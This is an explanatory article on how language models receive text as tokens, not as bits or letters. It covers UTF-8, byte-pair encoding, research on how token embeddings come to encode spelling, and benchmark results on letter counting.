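# Do language models process bits and bytes directly, or only through tokens?

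## What a language model receives: bits, bytes, characters and tokens

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far. The computer running the model stores this text as bits, which make up bytes and letters, but most language models don't work on any of these directly. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into chunks called tokens, replaces each token with a number, and passes only the numbers to the network. A common English word is often a single number that contains no information about the word's letters.

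A model can still answer many questions about letters and bits, sometimes because it has learned facts about its tokens and sometimes because it writes the letters out first. Telling these cases apart requires knowing exactly what input the model receives.

### Bits, bytes and characters

A bit is a 0 or a 1. A byte is eight bits, which allows 256 combinations, and programmers usually read it as a number from 0 to 255. To represent text as numbers, computers use Unicode, the international standard that gives each character a unique number called a code point. The code point for h is 104, and the code point for 誕 ("birth") is 35,477. Version 15.1 of the standard covers 149,813 characters (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*). UTF-8 stores each code point as one to four bytes. Plain English letters and digits take one byte each, and most Chinese characters take three.

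The first bits of each byte show how the bytes group into characters. A one-byte character starts with 0. The first byte of a three-byte character starts with 1110, and the next two bytes each start with 10. For 誕, the bytes are 11101000 10101010 10010101, or 232, 170 and 149. Apart from these marker bits, the other sixteen bits are the character's code point in binary.

Bits that someone types are a different matter from bits that a computer stores. A person who types 10110010 into a chat window has typed eight characters, not one byte. UTF-8 stores the digit 1 as the byte 49 and the digit 0 as the byte 48, so the string takes up eight bytes, or 64 bits:

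00110001 00110000 00110001 00110001 00110000 00110000 00110001 00110000

The byte 10110010 has the value 178. In UTF-8, a byte that begins with 10 can only continue a multi-byte character, so nobody can type this one on its own as text.

### Byte-pair encoding

The obvious way to feed text to a network is one number per character or per byte, but this makes the input long. A network can take in only a limited number of positions at once, and the computation needed to relate them grows steeply as their number increases. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could take in 1,024 positions. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per English token, so GPT-2 could take in roughly 4,000 characters of English at a time. With one byte per position, it could have taken in only 1,024 characters.

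Byte-pair encoding, or BPE, is the usual way to choose the chunks. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a method for compressing files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to translation software, which until then had a fixed list of words and no good way to deal with a word outside it. Their procedure starts with single characters as its symbols. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Zouhar, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Perspective on Byte-Pair Encoding*, state the rule formally. In slightly simpler notation, with x for the text as a sequence of symbols, each round finds

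$$(a^*, b^*) = \underset{(a,\,b)}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{freq}_x(a, b)$$

and then replaces every a* followed by b* with one new symbol, a*b*. The number of rounds is up to whoever builds the tokenizer.

Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a corpus of four words: *low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. They also add an end-of-word symbol to each word, which the table omits. At the start, the pair e, s occurs nine times, six in *newest* and three in *widest*. The pair s, t occurs just as often, and the program breaks the tie by choosing whichever pair it encountered first.

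| Round | Pair joined | Count | low ×5 | lower ×2 | newest ×6 | widest ×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est |

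Four merges shorten the corpus from 79 symbols to 47 and grow the vocabulary from ten symbols to fourteen. To split a new word, the tokenizer starts from its letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. It splits *lowest*, which never occurs in the corpus, into *low* and *est*.

The merge rule only counts pairs, though its results can look like grammar. Zouhar and colleagues show that BPE optimizes for compression, measured by the number of symbols its merges save. Because it takes the best pair at each step without looking ahead, it can miss the best list of merges. They prove a lower bound on its savings, which they estimate at about 37% of the best possible. BPE does not choose token boundaries to suit spelling or arithmetic.

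### Starting from the 256 byte values

Sennrich and colleagues started from characters. A model that should accept any text in any script would then need more than 130,000 base symbols before the first merge, according to Radford, Wu and colleagues in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2. For GPT-2, they started from the 256 possible bytes instead and merged those. Its vocabulary of 50,257 entries consists of the 256 bytes, 50,000 tokens made by merging and one marker for the end of a document.

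Karpathy and Turgutlu run the byte version of BPE on a paragraph of English. The most frequent pair is 101 followed by 32, the letter e and then a space, so that pair becomes symbol 256, the first free number. GPT-2's tokenizer would never make this merge. Radford and colleagues found that plain BPE wasted vocabulary entries on *dog.*, *dog!* and *dog?*, so they barred merges that mix letters, digits and punctuation. They made an exception for spaces, so a space is grouped with the word after it.

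Since every byte has its own token, no text can fall outside the vocabulary. At worst, the tokenizer uses one token per byte. The name "byte-level" misleads people because it describes only where the merging starts. Very little common text is still in single bytes when it reaches the network. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 248,320 entries in its vocabulary. Its tokens average 4.35 bytes in English and 3.84 in Chinese. About 16% of Chinese text arrives as single bytes, but that part is digits, punctuation and line breaks. Of the Chinese characters, 99.4% are encoded without single-byte tokens.

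Older tokenizers split text into more pieces, especially in languages other than English. *Doc 5 Tokens* (Whitney, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a Hindi greeting with 19 Unicode characters. GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into 31 tokens, many of them parts of characters. The newer o200k_base tokenizer, which OpenAI built for GPT-4o, produces 8.

### A word, two characters and a string of bits

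OpenAI publishes several of its tokenizers, so anyone can check what they do. GPT-4 used one called cl100k_base. Its successor, o200k_base, is still the standard example in *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), the August 2026 release of OpenAI's tokenizer library. Here is how GPT-4's tokenizer encodes four short strings.

| Text | Characters | Bytes in UTF-8 | Tokens in cl100k_base |
|---|---|---|---|
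| strawberry | 10 | 115 116 114 97 119 98 101 114 114 121 | str, aw, berry: 496, 675, 15717 |
| 誕 | 1 | 232 170 149 | two fragments: 45918, 243 |
| 生 | 1 | 231 148 159 | the whole character: 21990 |
| 10110010 | 8 | 49 48 49 49 48 48 49 48 | 101, 100, 10 |

The split of "strawberry" comes from *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (Legoktm, 2024), a blog post about a question that chatbots were then known for getting wrong. One r is in *str* and two are in *berry*, but nothing in the token numbers 496, 675 and 15717 indicates an r. The split also depends on the surrounding text. When a space comes before the word, as it usually does mid-sentence, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns the whole word into one token, number 101830.

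The two East Asian characters come from a Japanese birthday greeting in OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022). Both take three bytes, but 生 is common enough in the tokenizer's training text to have its own token and 誕 is not. The first two bytes of 誕 form one token and the last byte forms another. The network therefore does receive a single byte here, but under an arbitrary number, since the byte's value is 149 and its token's number is 243. In o200k_base, 誕 is still two tokens, while 生 has merged with the next character into 生日, the Chinese word for "birthday", which splits the Japanese word, 誕生日.

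How a tokenizer splits a string of bits depends on its rule for digits. GPT-2's tokenizer could merge digits into tokens of any length, depending on how frequently they occurred together, so 127 is one token but 677 is two, as Karpathy and Turgutlu point out. OpenAI's code for the later tokenizers, in the copy that Glama hosts, first splits digits into runs of at most three, from the left. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that GPT-4's vocabulary has an entry for every number of one, two or three digits. Each run therefore becomes one token, and 10110010 becomes three tokens, 101, 100 and 10. This splits the byte, but not into the two four-bit halves that programmers like to work with.

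Adding a 0 to the front also moves the token boundaries. The tokens become 010, 110 and 010, none of which was there before, although the binary value is the same. *IGC* (2025), a paper on attaching a calculator to a language model, found that Llama 3.1 8B also groups digits from the left. It explains that this makes numbers harder to handle because which token holds the units and which holds the thousands depends on the length of the whole number. *Tokenization counts* found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much better at arithmetic when commas forced them to group digits from the right. The first LLaMA models and Google's PaLM avoided the problem by giving every digit its own token, so they would receive the eight typed bits as eight separate tokens.

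### From token numbers to the next token

The network uses a token's number only to select a row in a table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. Qwen3.8-27B's table has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers each, about 1.27 billion numbers in all. The rest of the network computes with the embedding.

If someone renumbered GPT-4's vocabulary so that *str* became 12 and *aw* became 90,000, and rearranged the table's rows and the matching entries at the output end to fit, the model's predictions would stay the same. The digits of a token's number, and the bits in which the computer stores it, therefore carry no information that the network could use. A byte model, whose input units are single bytes, also looks each byte up in such a table, and its network receives the row for that byte rather than its eight bits.

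A language model cannot access the bits of its hardware either, for a similar reason. The processor stores embeddings and weights as bits, and its circuits multiply them bit by bit. But the network's operations are defined on the numbers those bits encode, and none of them takes "the third bit of this number in memory" as its input. Similarly, people cannot count their own nerve cells by introspection, even though human thought runs on them. If a model correctly answers that UTF-8 stores s as 01110011, the answer comes from tables of character codes in its training text or from arithmetic it learned there.

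The embeddings next pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2 and 64 in Qwen3.8-27B. In each layer the vector at a given position takes in information from earlier positions, in most models through an operation known as attention, and then undergoes some further computation of its own. By the later layers the vector at *berry* can reflect the whole word, and the sentence before it. From the vector at the last position the network computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. A program picks one entry, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, with t for the tokens:

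$$p(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

One run through the layers is called a forward pass. Its depth is fixed, so a problem that takes a hundred steps gets the same 64 layers as one that takes two. A model can work around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, because later passes receive those tokens as input.

Training adjusts the embeddings and the layers together to make the actual next token more probable. Developers build the tokenizer separately before this stage, often from a different mix of texts. Karpathy and Turgutlu add that developers typically convert all the training text to tokens in advance and can then discard the text. So in training, as in use, the network receives a letter on its own only where that letter is a token.

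### Three meanings of "native"

"Natively" has no settled technical meaning when applied to how a model handles bytes or bits. Three working definitions help to organize the evidence.

A unit is native *as input* if the model receives each instance of it at its own position, with its own embedding. The tokenizer alone determines this, so one can check it without running the network. In GPT-4, an r typed between two spaces meets this definition, but the r's in "strawberry" do not.

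A unit is native *as a representation* if vectors inside the network encode its identity and later computation uses that information. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some fact off the internal vectors, but a probe can succeed with information that the network never uses. Altering the vectors and checking whether the output changes to match gives stronger evidence that the network uses the information.

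Finally, a unit is native *in computation* if the network can perform an operation on it within a single forward pass, without writing out steps or using an outside tool. The operation always has to be named, because a model might be able to copy a string of bits in one pass but not compute its parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd).

A unit can be native in one of these ways and not in another. When eighty binary digits are written with spaces between them, GPT-4 receives each digit separately, but that alone does not enable the network to compute their parity in one pass. The letters of "strawberry" do not arrive separately, but a vector of several thousand numbers has ample room to encode all ten letters, and training may well have put that information there.

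## How a token's vector comes to hold its spelling

A common explanation for language models' spelling mistakes is that their input consists of tokens, not letters. When someone asks GPT-4o how many r's are in "strawberry", the model receives the word as token 101830, which contains no letters to count, so any correct answer has to come from something it learned in training.

The input doesn't show the model a word's letters, but the model could still know how the word is spelled. A person who hears a spelling question spoken aloud doesn't see the letters either, and can answer if they know how to spell the word. Whether a model can do the same depends on whether training gives it this kind of knowledge about its tokens, and in what form.

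### A table of letter counts

For counting letters, a model would need to know surprisingly little. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a string is the sum of the numbers for its tokens. Write z for a token, κ(z) for the text it stands for, and #ₐ for the count of the letter a:

$$\#_a(\kappa(z_1 z_2 \cdots z_n)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \#_a(\kappa(z_i))$$

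The proof takes one step. The tokens divide the string into pieces that do not overlap, so every a falls into exactly one piece. For GPT-4's three tokens, *str*, *aw* and *berry*, the sum is

$$\#_r(\text{strawberry}) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3$$

For GPT-4o's single token the sum has only one term, and the model would need to know that token 101830 contains three r's.

Because the vocabulary is finite, a table of these counts is finite too. For Qwen3.8-27B, which has 248,320 vocabulary entries, a table covering 26 letters would hold about 6.5 million small whole numbers, most of them zero. The model has enough space for this, since its embedding table alone holds 1.27 billion numbers.

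The proposition covers only ASCII characters, which are the basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks. GPT-4's tokenizer splits 誕 into two fragments, neither of which contains the whole character, so adding up the tokens' counts would give zero instead of one. Counting pairs of letters fails in the same way when a pair is split between tokens, as the *wb* in "strawberry" is split between *aw* and *berry*. Counts are also not enough to find the fifth letter of a word, because the model needs the length of each token and the order of its letters.

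Boman reports no experiments, and the proposition shows only that such a table could exist. A trained model might not contain the table, or might contain it but not add up its entries.

Learning the table also takes more work than the number of English words suggests. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists the ways GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" with and without a capital letter, a leading space or a leading punctuation mark, and these splits use 22 different tokens. "Apple" has 11 entries in the same vocabulary. Each entry has its own embedding, and nothing in the input indicates that they share a spelling.

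### What probes recover from the embeddings

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, tested whether token embeddings contain spelling information. They built a small network, SpellingBee, that spells a token letter by letter from its embedding. The embeddings came unchanged from published models: GPT-2, two sizes of RoBERTa (a model that learns by filling in masked words) and the Arabic model AraBERT. They trained SpellingBee on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows the percentage of test tokens it spelled without a mistake.

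| Source of the embeddings | Any training tokens | No close relatives in training |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 27.3 | 15.7 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 31.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT2-Medium | 32.9 | 16.5 |
| AraBERT-Large | 40.9 | 19.5 |
| Random vectors | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The right-hand column shows the results after controlling for a shortcut. A probe trained on *dog* may guess the spelling of *dogs* because their embeddings are similar, so Itzhak and Levy removed each test token's 20 nearest neighbours from the training set, along with any word that shares its dictionary form. This roughly halved the scores, but the probe still spelled about one in six unfamiliar tokens perfectly, even though the embeddings had been trained only to help predict text.

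The scores probably understate how much spelling information the models contain. SpellingBee can detect only spelling that the embeddings encode in much the same way across the vocabulary. If a model stored each token's letters separately in its later layers, the probe would miss them.

In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) asked an easier question, whether a token contains a given letter. They trained one classifier per letter, on sets in which half the tokens contained it. In their main result, the F1 score (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms) was 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model larger than GPT-2, compared with 84.3 for GPT-2 and around 50 for random vectors.

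Those headline figures are too high. Sato and Sasano (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* that the figures match the results for the letter z alone. Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown by letter supports this. For GPT-J, they report scores above 93 for the easiest letters, such as q and z, and 83 to 86 for the vowels, which are the hardest. An average of 93.7 does not fit that range.

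Sato and Sasano also controlled for token length, which can inflate a classifier's accuracy. A ten-letter token is more likely to contain an e than a three-letter one, and embeddings carry some information about length, so a classifier can do well by guessing from length. With token lengths balanced, the classifiers were right 84.0% of the time for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2, where guessing gives 50%. The effect is weaker, but the classifiers still beat guessing, and they still do better on GPT-J, the larger model.

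A yes-or-no probe does not establish Boman's table, though. It gives the same answer whether a token has one r or two, and that difference matters for *berry*, which has two.

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested somewhat newer models of about seven billion parameters by probing their embeddings for the letter at each position. For three of the four models, the probe identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, and each later letter less often. Yet one of the three, LLaMA3-8B, spelled 94.41% of the same tokens correctly after a few examples. Much of its spelling information must therefore be in its layers, or in the embedding in a form the probe cannot read.

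When Hiraoka and Inui ran their probes on each layer of LLaMA3-8B, accuracy jumped just under halfway through the layers. These probes read the vector at the position where the model is about to write the next letter. Any model that spells well would therefore show high accuracy in the last layers, so the location of the jump is more informative. It suggests that the model looks up or reassembles a token's letters partway through the forward pass. Training thus puts some of a token's spelling into its embedding, and the layers add more when the task requires it.

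### How spelling gets into the training signal

Hardly anyone writes that *berry* has two r's, so it is odd that models learn this. Text occasionally spells words out, as in "t h e", but that is probably not the main source. If it were, models should know the spellings of common tokens best, but Kaushal and Mahowald found no such advantage in GPT-J, where rarer tokens were, if anything, slightly easier.

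Some of the spelling information comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a vector that marks a token as an adverb also indicates that the token probably contains a y. To measure this effect, Kaushal and Mahowald trained classifiers to predict letters from grammatical categories instead of embeddings. The better version reached an F1 score of 61, against 50 for the control. It did best on letters such as s and y, which mark plurals and adverbs, but scored well below classifiers trained on the real embeddings.

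Their other proposal is that models learn spelling because tokenizers split related strings in different ways. They give these examples from the GPT family's tokenizer:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| dictionary, after a space | dictionary |
| dictionary, no space | d, ictionary |
| dictionaries, after a space | diction, aries |
| dictionaries, no space | d, iction, aries |
| dicionary (a misspelling) | d, icion, ary |

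To predict text well, a model has to treat all of these as nearly the same word. It could memorize each correspondence separately, but Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like this one is split in over 200 different ways in a sample of web text and books. A model that knows the letters in each token can match all of these splits, including ones that never came up in training.

The researchers tested the idea on simple word vectors, which take much less compute to train than a language model. With the standard tokenizer, the letter classifiers scored 63.2. When the researchers split 5% of the words at random into other valid tokens, the score rose to 66.0. At 50%, it fell to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared too rarely in their small corpus. The effect was small but consistent across repeated runs.

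Sato and Sasano investigated further by training a small GPT-style model on altered text. On ordinary text, their classifiers were right 66.7% of the time. When they replaced each token with a fixed random string, which keeps the grammar but removes the link between spelling and meaning, accuracy fell to 53.8%. That link matters because letter groups such as *-ly* tend to go with particular meanings and uses.

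Sato and Sasano then replaced every letter in the text with a random one, leaving nothing to learn about English. They expected 50% and got 58.2%. The tokenizer caused the difference. BPE joins certain pairs wherever they occur, so two tokens can be adjacent only if its rules didn't join them, and that depends on the letters at the boundary. A model that learns which tokens follow which therefore learns something about their letters. When they built a simplified tokenizer with known rules, the effect appeared again, at 62.4%. It vanished when they replaced each token with a random one of the same length.

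So although tokens don't show their letters, the way the tokenizer splits words gives the model some information about spelling. This signal is weak, and none of these small experiments shows how much each source contributes in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

### The Strawberry Problem

Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, studied when this learning happens. They describe the difficulty with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let W be a word, C its letters and X the surrounding text. The word fixes its letters completely, but writers take spelling for granted and rarely mention it, so the text reveals little about them:

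$$\hat{I}(X;C) \ll I(W;C)$$

Cosma and colleagues put the left-hand side at nearly zero for a model trained on tokens alone. Probing results show that this is a little too low, but the left-hand side is still smaller than the right.

A clean test uses an artificial language. Its vocabulary consists of single characters and random "words" that all have the same length, either 4, 6 or 8 letters. The total vocabulary ranges from 256 to 32,768 entries. Sentences are random sequences of words with no grammar. If a task damages a word, the tokenizer splits the result into single characters, because the vocabulary has no pieces of intermediate size. To solve such a task, the network has to learn, from the tasks alone, which single-character tokens correspond to each word token.

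Seven of the 19 tasks involve words, and twelve involve characters. This table groups them, with examples based on the sentence "Strawberries are red and sweet."

| Level | Operation | Tasks | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Remove a given word, or every K-th word | 2 | Strawberries are and sweet. |
| Words | Replace one word with another | 1 | Strawberries red red and sweet. |
| Words | Swap words or reverse their order, and undo either | 4 | sweet. and red are Strawberries |
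| Characters | Remove a given letter, remove every K-th letter, or keep only every K-th | 3 | Stawbeies ae ed and sweet. |
| Characters | Replace one letter with another | 1 | Strawbsrriss ars rsd and swsst. |
| Characters | Capitalize every K-th letter or every K-th word | 2 | StrAwbErrIes arE rEd And swEet. |
| Characters | Swap letters, reverse each word or reverse the whole sentence, and undo each | 6 | seirrebwartS era der dna .teews |

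K in the table is a number given with the task, unrelated to word length. None of the tasks involves counting. An answer is correct only if it matches the target exactly.

The network was small, with 10 million parameters in eight layers, and was trained for 750,000 steps of 64 examples each. It learned the word tasks easily. On the character tasks, its accuracy stayed low for a long stretch of training and then rose abruptly. This rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer words, and in some settings it never happened.

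Cosma and colleagues explain the delay with percolation, a theory of how a network of scattered links suddenly becomes connected once it has enough of them. Here the links run between each word token and its letters, and training adds them gradually. Below a threshold the model has isolated facts about individual tokens. Above it, the facts connect and the model begins to generalize. With |V| for the size of the vocabulary and K for the letters per word, the theory predicts

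$$\text{steps before the rise} \propto \sqrt{|V| \cdot K}$$

Going from 256 entries to 32,768 multiplies the vocabulary by 128, so the rise should come about 11 times later. Doubling the word length should make it come about 1.4 times later. When the researchers rescaled their training curves by this formula, the rises lined up.

They conclude that models learn which letters belong to a token in the same way they learn which properties belong to a concept, such as that strawberries are red. The match supports this but doesn't prove it, because another process with the same square-root dependence would fit equally well. It does suggest that spelling is ordinary factual knowledge, which models acquire slowly because there are many separate facts and little evidence for each.

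The artificial language leaves out grammar, meaning and varied splits, which help real models, but real text has its own difficulties, such as rare words and tokens of unequal length. When Cosma and colleagues repeated the tasks on Wikipedia sentences with the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 tokenizers, their plain network never learned the character tasks. They warn that growing vocabularies will make the problem worse. But LLaMA3-8B has 128,256 vocabulary entries, four times as many as LLaMA-2, and spells most of its tokens correctly. They measured the delay in a small network with a fixed training budget, and far larger models evidently get past it.

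To fix this, they give the network the letters directly. An added one-layer module reads each token's characters and their positions within the token. At every layer of the main network, a token's vector can then take in information from the characters of that token and earlier ones. The main network still reads and writes whole tokens, so its sequences stay short. The module adds about a million parameters.

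With the module, the model learned the character tasks early in training, at about the same time for every vocabulary size and word length. The module also helped greatly on the Wikipedia sentences. A much narrower version worked nearly as well, and connecting the module at only one layer worked best in the middle of the network. The depth of the network and the difficulty of the tasks had not changed, so the bottleneck for this small model was the missing link between tokens and letters.

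### Splitting the same word in different ways

Developers can also give a model information about spelling without changing the network, by deliberately varying how the tokenizer splits the training text. Kaushal and Mahowald noticed the same kind of variation occurring by accident.

*BPE-Dropout* (2019) varies how words are split during training by leaving out merges at random. At each step of splitting a word, the program discards each available merge with probability p, usually 0.1, before choosing one. With the merges from the earlier four-word corpus, plain BPE splits *lowest* into *low* and *est*. If the program discards the merge of *lo* and *w* when no other merge is available, it stops with *lo*, *w* and *est*. At p = 0 the method is plain BPE, and at p = 1 it splits every word into characters. After training, the tokenizer goes back to p = 0.

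In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) tokenize the text as usual and then split some of the tokens. At each step, the program picks a token at random and, if two other vocabulary entries together spell the same string, replaces the token with such a pair. *Example* might become *exam* and *ple*, and a later step might split *exam* again. By default, the program takes one step for every ten tokens. Every piece is already in the vocabulary, so the method works on a pretrained model. BPE-dropout can produce pieces outside the vocabulary, because BPE tokenizers may discard intermediate pieces that never appear in their final output.

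Sims and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models with each method and then fine-tuned them on word puzzles, such as which of four words has the most n's or which contains *ec*. The model trained with StochasTok soon reached almost perfect accuracy. The one trained on ordinary tokens never reached high accuracy, and the one trained with BPE-dropout was in between. All the models received the puzzles in ordinary tokens rather than finer pieces, so the StochasTok model was using something it had learned about those tokens in its earlier training.

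Inside the model trained with StochasTok, the vectors for different splits of the same word grew more alike from layer to layer, which did not happen in the ordinarily trained model. The method also worked late in training. After 30,000 ordinary steps, a model learned the puzzles almost perfectly with 2,000 more steps of StochasTok, but not with 2,000 more ordinary steps. A similar treatment improved the original GPT-2.

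All of these models are small, the text is English, and the puzzles required fine-tuning. Within those limits, the experiments give good evidence that ordinary training leaves models with patchy knowledge of spelling because of how it presents the text, and that occasionally splitting the text into different tokens improves that knowledge considerably. Doing so makes training sequences slightly longer.

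### Building the vector from bytes

A more direct method is to compute each token's embedding from its bytes, so that the spelling is there from the start. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, replaces the learned table with a fixed code. The code has one slot for every combination of a byte value and a position in the token. With 256 byte values and 32 positions, that makes 8,192 slots. For a token with bytes b₁ to b_L, the slot for byte value v at position p holds

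$$k_{v,p} = \begin{cases} 1/\sqrt{L} & \text{if } p \le L \text{ and } b_p = v \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each byte of the token therefore fills one slot, and the other slots are zero. The name comes from the Kronecker product, which here combines a list marking the byte's value with a list marking its position. Dividing by √L keeps long and short tokens on the same scale.

The token *berry* has the bytes 98, 101, 114, 114 and 121. Its code is zero except in five slots, each holding 1/√5, or about 0.447. The two r's fill the slots for byte 114 at positions 3 and 4, so the code records where they are. Adding up all the slots for byte 114 and multiplying by √5 gives 2, the entry required for Boman's table. A learned matrix then converts the code into a vector of the network's width, and training determines what remains of this arrangement.

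Tokens with the same bytes in the same positions get similar codes. *Separate* and the misspelling *seperate* match in seven of eight positions, for a similarity of 0.88. But *compute* and *commute* score 0.86, and *run* and *RUN* score zero, because capital letters are different bytes. Learned embeddings, by contrast, depend far more on usage than on spelling. In six published models that Shravan examined, the nearest neighbours of *run* were mostly versions of the same word with a capital, a space or a full stop, ahead of *runs* and *running*.

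Shravan trained GPT-2-sized models of 124 million parameters with and without the code, three times each. The version with the code had a loss (its average error in predicting the next token) of 3.295, against 3.378 for the standard version. It also kept its top prediction in 55.5% of 110 misspelled prompts, compared with 47.3% for the standard version. Shravan acknowledges that some of the gain may come from another difference between the models, since the standard one used a single table for both input and output while the new one had a separate output table. The tests also measure prediction and robustness to typos, so they give little evidence about whether the model can answer questions about letters.

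Rabe and colleagues did test that with a related design. They kept the learned embedding for each token and averaged it with a vector built from the token's first 16 bytes, again marked by position. This lowered the loss of their largest model, which has roughly 800 million parameters, from 2.912 to 2.897. They estimate that reaching the same loss without the change would take about 8% more computation.

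Itzhak and Levy had earlier found even less benefit. They trained embeddings to encode spelling, and a new probe could then spell 93.5% of unseen tokens from them. They then trained RoBERTa-Large starting from these embeddings. By step 1,000, its loss was within 0.01 of that of a model started from random embeddings. Their model could overwrite the spelling information during training, whereas Rabe and colleagues supply it throughout, but in both cases it did little to improve ordinary text prediction. This small benefit may explain why models learn spelling so slowly in standard training.

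The gain on letter tasks was larger but uneven. Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% for counting letters but stayed at zero for reversing a word. For example, the models returned *wheat* unchanged when asked to reverse it.

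## Counting and locating letters in a single pass

Most language models in use get no such help with spelling. To say how many r's are in "strawberry" without writing any intermediate text, such a model has to retrieve the letters, pick out the r's, count them and output "3" in a single forward pass.

Errors can arise at any of these steps, and researchers disagree about which one causes them. Some argue that tokenization hides the letters, while others argue that models represent the letters well enough but fail to count them.

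### CharBench

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) introduces a test about a hundred times larger than earlier ones of this kind. Uzan and Pinter drew 175,000 strings at random from MiniPile, a general text collection, with equal coverage of every length from four to ten characters. The model's four tasks are to count how often a letter appears (s in *mississippi*, 4), count the different letters in a word (*balloon*, 5), find the first position of a letter (e in *cheese*, 2) and find its last position (n in *cinnamon*, 7). Positions start from 0.

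The prompt allows only a number as the answer, so the model cannot spell the word first. Uzan and Pinter chose seven models with public tokenizers so they could compare each answer with how the tokenizer had split the word. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the averages as they reported them.

| Model | Count a letter | Count different letters | First position | Last position |
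|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9 | 43.1 | 34.1 | 20.7 |
| Average | 77.3 | 48.0 | 43.6 | 32.4 |

The strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks. The hardest is finding a letter's last position, and only GPT-4o finds last positions about as well as first positions. All seven models date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores describe an older generation.

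Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with properties of the word and its tokens. A correlation of −1 means accuracy falls in an exact straight line as the property increases, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. In each cell below, the first number is the average over the seven models and the second is for GPT-4o, the most accurate.

| Property | Count a letter | Count different letters | First position | Last position |
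|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | −0.21 / −0.10 | −0.38 / −0.30 | −0.19 / −0.14 | −0.19 / −0.18 |
| Size of the correct answer | −0.31 / −0.34 | −0.23 / −0.10 | −0.31 / −0.17 | 0.07 / −0.13 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 / 0.01 | −0.14 / −0.11 | 0.00 / 0.06 | −0.04 / 0.02 |
| Characters per token | −0.14 / −0.08 | −0.22 / −0.18 | −0.16 / −0.16 | −0.13 / −0.19 |
| Length of the token that holds the letter | – | – | −0.23 / −0.25 | −0.15 / −0.26 |

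The number of tokens hardly matters when models count a letter. Counting errors are more common in longer words and, above all, when the letter occurs more often. The length of the token containing the letter also matters when models have to locate it. For GPT-4o, that length matters more than any other property on both position tasks, but this is not true on average across the seven models.

For GPT-4o, token length correlates with errors more strongly than word length does. If long tokens did harm only because they occur in long words, the correlation should be weaker, so word length alone probably doesn't explain the effect. A likelier reason is that letters deep inside a token are harder to locate, which would fit Hiraoka and Inui's finding that embeddings reveal a token's first letter more reliably than its later ones.

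Some weaker models show a different pattern on last positions. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B were right much more often when the letter was near the end of the word, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.47. Models tended to answer this question with too high a number. Guesses near the end are correct when the letter happens to be there, so part of the weaker models' modest accuracy may come from guessing.

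### What a weak correlation can show

These correlations look small, but the scale is misleading when one of the two quantities is just right or wrong. In that case the correlation between correctness and a property x is

$$r = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{right}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_x}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where the two averages are taken over the right and the wrong answers, s is the property's standard deviation (its typical spread), and p is the share of right answers. GPT-4o counts letters correctly 89.5% of the time, which makes the square root about 0.31. Its correlation of −0.34 with the true count therefore means that the count was, on average, 1.1 standard deviations higher in the questions it got wrong. That is a large difference. For the number of tokens, the difference is 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

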